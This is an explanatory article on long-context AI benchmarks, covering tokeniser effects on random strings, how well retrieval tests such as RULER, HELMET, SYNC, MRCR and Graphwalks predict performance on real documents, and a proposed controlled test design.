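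### How tokenisers split random strings

Tokenisers typically build their vocabularies by merging characters that often occur together in ordinary text. Random strings contain few such sequences, so they split into irregular tokens, much shorter than the average prose token of about five characters. *StringLLM* (2024) measured the average characters per token for three models. The last row uses the rate for hashes to estimate the number of tokens in a 36-character UUID.

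| | Gemma 2 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in many languages | 2.53 | 1.73 | 2.13 |
| Random printable characters | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| Hashes | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.67 |
| Estimated tokens per UUID | 32 | 34 | 22 |

A model with 99% accuracy per token would reproduce a UUID correctly 80% of the time if the tokeniser split it into 22 tokens, and 71% of the time if it split it into 34, so the tokeniser alone can shift the score. *how long is a pie ce of string ?* (2026) shows that tokenisers differ on ordinary words too. Claude's splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five.

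The same characters can also become different tokens in different places. In an example from *Debugging code world models* (2026), a hyphen followed by a full stop is a single token by itself, but that token doesn't appear when the tokeniser splits "a-.-.b". A model that searches for the token won't find it there. HashHop could have this problem, because many tokenisers attach a space to whatever follows it, and a hash follows a space on the right of a pair but starts a line on the left. A tester can reduce the risk by putting the same characters around a string wherever it appears.

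Several results suggest that odd tokens are a fairly minor obstacle, although none of them comes from a retrieval test. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models ordinary benchmark questions split into tokens at random points. Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1 87.7% and OLMo-2 73.1%. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted the items in lists of random strings more accurately than in lists of common words, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens. *StringLLM* separated the characters of hashes with spaces, which hardly changed how well models could manipulate the hashes. For example, Gemma 2's accuracy went from 21.0% to 21.2%.

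*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that the best current models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones, as the models in Chroma's copying experiment did. Qwen3.5 returned 112 empty answers in these tests, none of them for a random string. If such a model does badly on a list of random pairs, it probably has trouble finding the right entry rather than writing it out.

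## Which tests predict performance on real long documents

A retrieval test is fair for a given purpose if the models that do best on it also do best at the work it is meant to represent. Random-string retrieval could measure memory perfectly and still be a poor guide for a law firm choosing a model to read contracts. Researchers can check whether a test is fair by ranking many models on both the test and realistic tasks, then comparing the rankings.

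### How closely two rankings agree

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. For each model, take the difference d between its ranks on the two tests. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports scores at 128,000 tokens on a benchmark of the same name, which is made up mostly of applied tasks such as summarising novels and legal documents.

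| Model | RULER score | HELMET score | RULER rank | HELMET rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 63.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.6 | 50.7 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 47.0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.8 | 54.1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.8 | 49.3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.3 | 62.7 | 6 | 2 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/210, or 0.14. More than half of that total comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hsieh and colleagues measured 94.4 on RULER for a model of the same name, and replacing 65.3 with that score raises ρ to 0.66. Correlations over a few models are fragile. Even if two tests are unrelated, ρ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for six models and 0.17 for 35.

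The plain needle test is even worse at ranking these six models. Five scored 100%, and the sixth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45.3% but came second on HELMET.

Hsieh and colleagues chose RULER's 13 tasks after testing eight open models on 18 candidate tasks at several input lengths. They grouped the tasks whose scores rose and fell together and dropped those that nearly duplicated others. Retrieval, variable tracking, word counting and question answering each formed a separate group. This suggests that RULER measures several abilities, although two tasks can correlate because both get harder as the input grows. The study compared RULER's tasks only with each other, so it can't show that any of them predicts performance on practical work. Hsieh and colleagues say they couldn't verify that link because there was a lack of realistic long-context tasks that are easy to score.

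### Synthetic and applied tasks in HELMET

Later in 2024, Yen and colleagues compared scores on synthetic tests and applied tasks for 35 instruction-tuned models at 128,000 tokens. The plain needle test's correlation with applied tasks was never above 0.8, and the RULER average's stayed below 0.85. Retrieval from a list of competing needles predicted applied scores better than retrieval from essays. Questions about retrieved Wikipedia passages, where the other passages are relevant but don't contain the answer, predicted them better still. The plain test was a weaker predictor partly because most models scored close to either 100% or zero on it, so it did little to rank them.

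Stronger models tend to do better at everything, which raises the correlation between almost any two tests. A correlation just under 0.8 is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that one test predicts performance on the other.

Yen and colleagues also published category scores for 22 of the models at this length. Their synthetic recall score averages four of the harder retrieval tasks, two of which use lists of UUID pairs. The next table shows rank correlations calculated from the category scores.

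| Applied task | Synthetic recall | Questions about retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long documents | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Summarising | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Learning from many examples | 0.23 | −0.08 |

Synthetic recall is clearly the weaker predictor in the first row, but one model accounts for much of the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fifth on recall with 94.7% and last on long documents with 12.6%. Yen and colleagues read its answers and found that it often ignored the required format and sometimes refused to answer because of copyright concerns. Without Claude, the correlations in the first row are 0.71 and 0.85. Questions about retrieved passages also have an advantage because they resemble the task being predicted.

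The third row is a reason not to treat performance on long inputs as a single ability. In that task, the model learns from thousands of examples to sort short texts into numbered categories. Mistral Nemo, which had almost the worst recall, scored 84.0%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 28.1%.

A random-string task can also reverse a comparison between two models. Yen and colleagues thought it suspicious that Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 3.1 70B on InfiniteBench, averaging 46.7 to 43.7 over nine tasks. The whole gap comes from key-value retrieval, which uses random strings. The smaller model scored 55.0% on it and the larger one 2.6%. On the other eight tasks the larger model leads by 48.9 to 45.6, and it did better at both summarising and answering questions about novels. The average without the random-string task would therefore have been a better guide for someone choosing between the two models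 to read documents.

Even a good test will seem to be a poor predictor if the realistic task is scored with an unreliable metric. On summaries of novels at 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 17.0 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.3 on ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap. When a language model checked the summaries against a list of key points, GPT-4o scored 32.9 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.3. An output that repeated one sentence hundreds of times still scored 12.3 on ROUGE.

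### Changing the question but not the input

There is little newer evidence on prediction. Cao, Zou and Wang (2025), in *SYNC*, compared synthetic tasks with realistic ones, including questions about multiple documents and about code from LongBench v2. They used 14 models and averaged the correlations at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

| Synthetic task | Average correlation with realistic tasks |
|---|---|
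| Shortest path through a graph | 0.57 |
| Neighbours of one point in a graph | 0.56 |
| Several numbers for one key, in essays | 0.56 |
| Translation through several invented languages | 0.52 |
| List of UUID pairs | 0.48 |

UUID pairs rank last, but a gap of 0.09 is weak evidence with only 14 models. The average correlation among the realistic tasks may be more useful. It was only 0.51, so no single test can predict all of them well.

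SYNC's main contribution is its design. RULER uses a different input for each task, so when scores differ, either the input or the question could be responsible. Cao and colleagues ask three questions about the same input. For the graph tasks, they scatter statements such as "There is a directed edge from Node 1 to Node 2" through repetitive filler. The model must list the points that one point leads to, find the shortest path between two points, or find the longest path in the whole graph. At 64,000 tokens the results were:

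| Model | Neighbours | Shortest path | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 77.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.7 | 76.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.7 | 46.0 | 16.0 |

All three models could find individual links, so the lower scores come from what they had to do with the links. Llama's sudden fall to 11.3% on the first task at 128,000 tokens has a different cause. Cao and colleagues read the outputs of open models at that length and found that the models often no longer followed the instructions.

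*NeedleBench* (2024) varies information density, its term for how much of the input is relevant to the answer. Its sparse tasks hide a few facts in irrelevant text. In its dense task, the input consists of statements about family relationships, and the model has to trace a person's ancestry through them. Density is different from incompressibility. A list of UUID pairs is incompressible, but only one pair is needed to answer the question. Text2JSON, which requires the model to extract most of the facts from an ordinary text, is dense but much more compressible than the list.

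### The tests that developers report now

Developers of the largest models have mostly moved on to harder tests, two of which come from OpenAI. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) explains that MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) puts several requests in the same format, along with their replies, into a long distracting text, and the model must return the reply to a particular request. For instance, if a conversation contains eight requests for a poem about the same animal, the model may have to reproduce the fifth poem. Word matching would find all eight, so the model also has to keep track of their order. Choosing at random would be right only 12.5% of the time. Because the text is prose, any difficulty comes mainly from the distractors rather than from incompressibility.

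Graphwalks is closer to HashHop. Its input is a list of one-way links between random hashes. In one version, the model gets a starting hash and must find all the hashes a certain number of steps away. In the other, it must find a hash's "parents", all the hashes that link to it. In HashHop each hash leads to at most one other, but in Graphwalks it can lead to several, and a model that misses one link can miss a whole branch.

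GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on the eight-needle version of MRCR at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million, according to Willison. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% in the same ranges, according to Küstür (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*.

Older models differed far more. The next table shows scores at a million tokens from a 2026 comparison by the website CodingFleet.

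| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle | 96% | 89% | 99% |
| Eight needles | 74% | 56% | 89% |
| MRCR, eight needles | 74.0% | 32.2% | 26.3% |

Gemini did best on the ordinary needle tests and worst on MRCR. CodingFleet collected these figures from several publishers, so the settings may not match. MRCR scores can also vary for reasons that probably have little to do with memory. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the next version scored 32.2%, a drop CodingFleet attributes to calibration.

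Looking up one item in a list of random strings no longer separates the strongest models, at least at moderate lengths. In Yen and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o correctly answered 99.8% of InfiniteBench's key-value questions. Models still scored well below 100% on Graphwalks at a million tokens in CodingFleet's comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 45.4% on finding hashes several steps away and 58.5% on finding parents, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40% and 72.0%. Each model led on one of the two tasks, so even a test made of random hashes doesn't produce a single ranking.

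No MRCR or Graphwalks scores appear to be public for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional work, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but none on long inputs. Based on GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores, simple random-string lookup is probably too easy to distinguish between these models. It is unknown whether Graphwalks can still distinguish between them.

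### Evidence that documents already contain

*WildTrace* (2026) uses 214 existing sources, mainly technical incident reports and lesser-known fiction, with nothing planted in them. Chen, Liu and colleagues first look for passages far apart that together support a conclusion, then write a question. In one work of fiction of about 950,000 tokens, missing letters make two innocent characters look guilty. The model has to compare the two cases using two passages about 9% of the way through and three at 80% to 82%. In one case an aunt burned the letters on purpose, and in the other a marriage certificate and an account of lost wartime contact clear the character.

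The checks are at least as valuable as the questions. Chen and colleagues rejected the 38% of candidate questions that models could answer without the document, from general knowledge or memory of the source. They also removed passages one at a time and rejected questions that a model could still answer. They kept 481 of the 3,506 candidates.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 18 models in July 2026, with 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 72.6% and GPT-5.5 with 71.0%. The margins of error of the first two overlap. Models averaged 70% on reasoning from several clues to one answer, but 49% on reasoning about what would have happened if some event had gone differently.

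Some scores are low because a model gets zero if the document doesn't fit in its context window. Three language models grade the answers against a list of required points without seeing the document, which could also introduce errors. WildTrace is still a better target for prediction than most earlier collections, because its questions are hard to answer by spotting an odd sentence. Chen and colleagues didn't run needle or random-string tests on the same 18 models, so nobody yet knows which of those tests would best predict the WildTrace ranking.

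They also agree that a useful memory can discard wording. They say it should lose redundant detail first and keep the facts and relationships that a question depends on.

### Controls for a fairer test

The evidence supports six controls:

- Use pairs of inputs that match in length, layout and question and differ only in compressibility, so that extra distractors can't explain a drop in scores.
- Measure how far each input compresses, and publish the ratio of compressed to original size. Labels such as "essays" and "noise" say little about how much a model has to store.
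- Keep the question unknown until the model has read the input, and make many questions possible. If the system shrinks its cache, it should do so before the question arrives.
- Set the similarity of the distractors to the needle, and report it.
- Run a keyword search on the same questions. If it scores 100%, a high score from a model is no reason to prefer the model to a search program. Questions like NoLiMa's would make such a search fail.
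- Ask the same questions about a very short input. A model that fails there has trouble with the task itself, such as copying the answer or following the format. Chroma similarly kept the task equally complex at every length, so that length alone could explain a drop.

A modest test can meet all six. Suppose the target is a sentence such as "The code for amber falcon is river copper window maple." Each code has four words, drawn at random from a list of 1,024 words that are single tokens for every model in the comparison. A word then carries 10 bits and a code 40. The tester puts the target among 1,023 other sentences of the same length, which makes about 11,000 tokens, and prepares four versions:

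| Version | The other 1,023 sentences | Random bits in codes or filler words |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | other names, each with its own random code | 40,960 |
| Repeating records | other names, sharing 16 codes between them | 4,736 |
| Random filler | "Nobody ever asked about the words …", with four new random words each time | 40,960 |
| Repeating filler | the same filler sentence every time | 80 |

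In the second version, the 16 codes take 640 bits, and specifying which code each of the 1,024 names has takes another 4 bits per name. The target, its code and its position are the same in all four versions.

The names are all the combinations of 32 first words and 32 second words, so each name shares a word with 62 others. Testing a second set of names with no words in common would show how much this overlap affects the results. Storing the names and their shuffled order takes about 9,400 bits in either version with records. Even with an ideal compressor, the compressed random records would therefore be only about 3.6 times as large as the compressed repeating ones. The tester should report the ratio that an actual compressor achieves.

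The prompt begins with "Read the following text", without mentioning codes, and ends with the question. In the two versions with records, the question can be about any of the 1,024 names. In the filler versions, the needle is deliberately recognisable, because these versions measure how much that helps. With 500 targets and a score of 90%, the standard error is 1.3 points, so a difference of less than about four points between versions may be noise.

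Two adjustments make the scores comparable. The first corrects for guessing. In the repeating records, a model that remembered the 16 codes but not who had which would guess right one time in 16, so the corrected score is (s − 1/16)/(15/16), where s is the share of correct answers. A score of 90.6% becomes 90%. The second is to score the four words separately, so that one wrong word doesn't count as a complete failure.

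For the short baseline, the tester keeps the target sentence and 15 others, about 176 tokens. A keyword search for the name will find every target in every version, so this tests what a model retains but is a poor test of whether anyone needs the model to retain it.

A fixed-memory model that runs short of space should do better on repeating records than on random ones. If a full-attention model scores the same on both but higher with filler, similar names probably explain the difference. A model that does well only with repeating filler is probably using the shortcut that Magic described.

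To find out whether the test also predicts performance on practical work, researchers would have to run it on 30 or more models and compare the rankings with those on a collection such as WildTrace. If scores on random records predicted the WildTrace ranking no better than scores on repeating records, people choosing a model to read documents would have little reason to test it with incompressible text.
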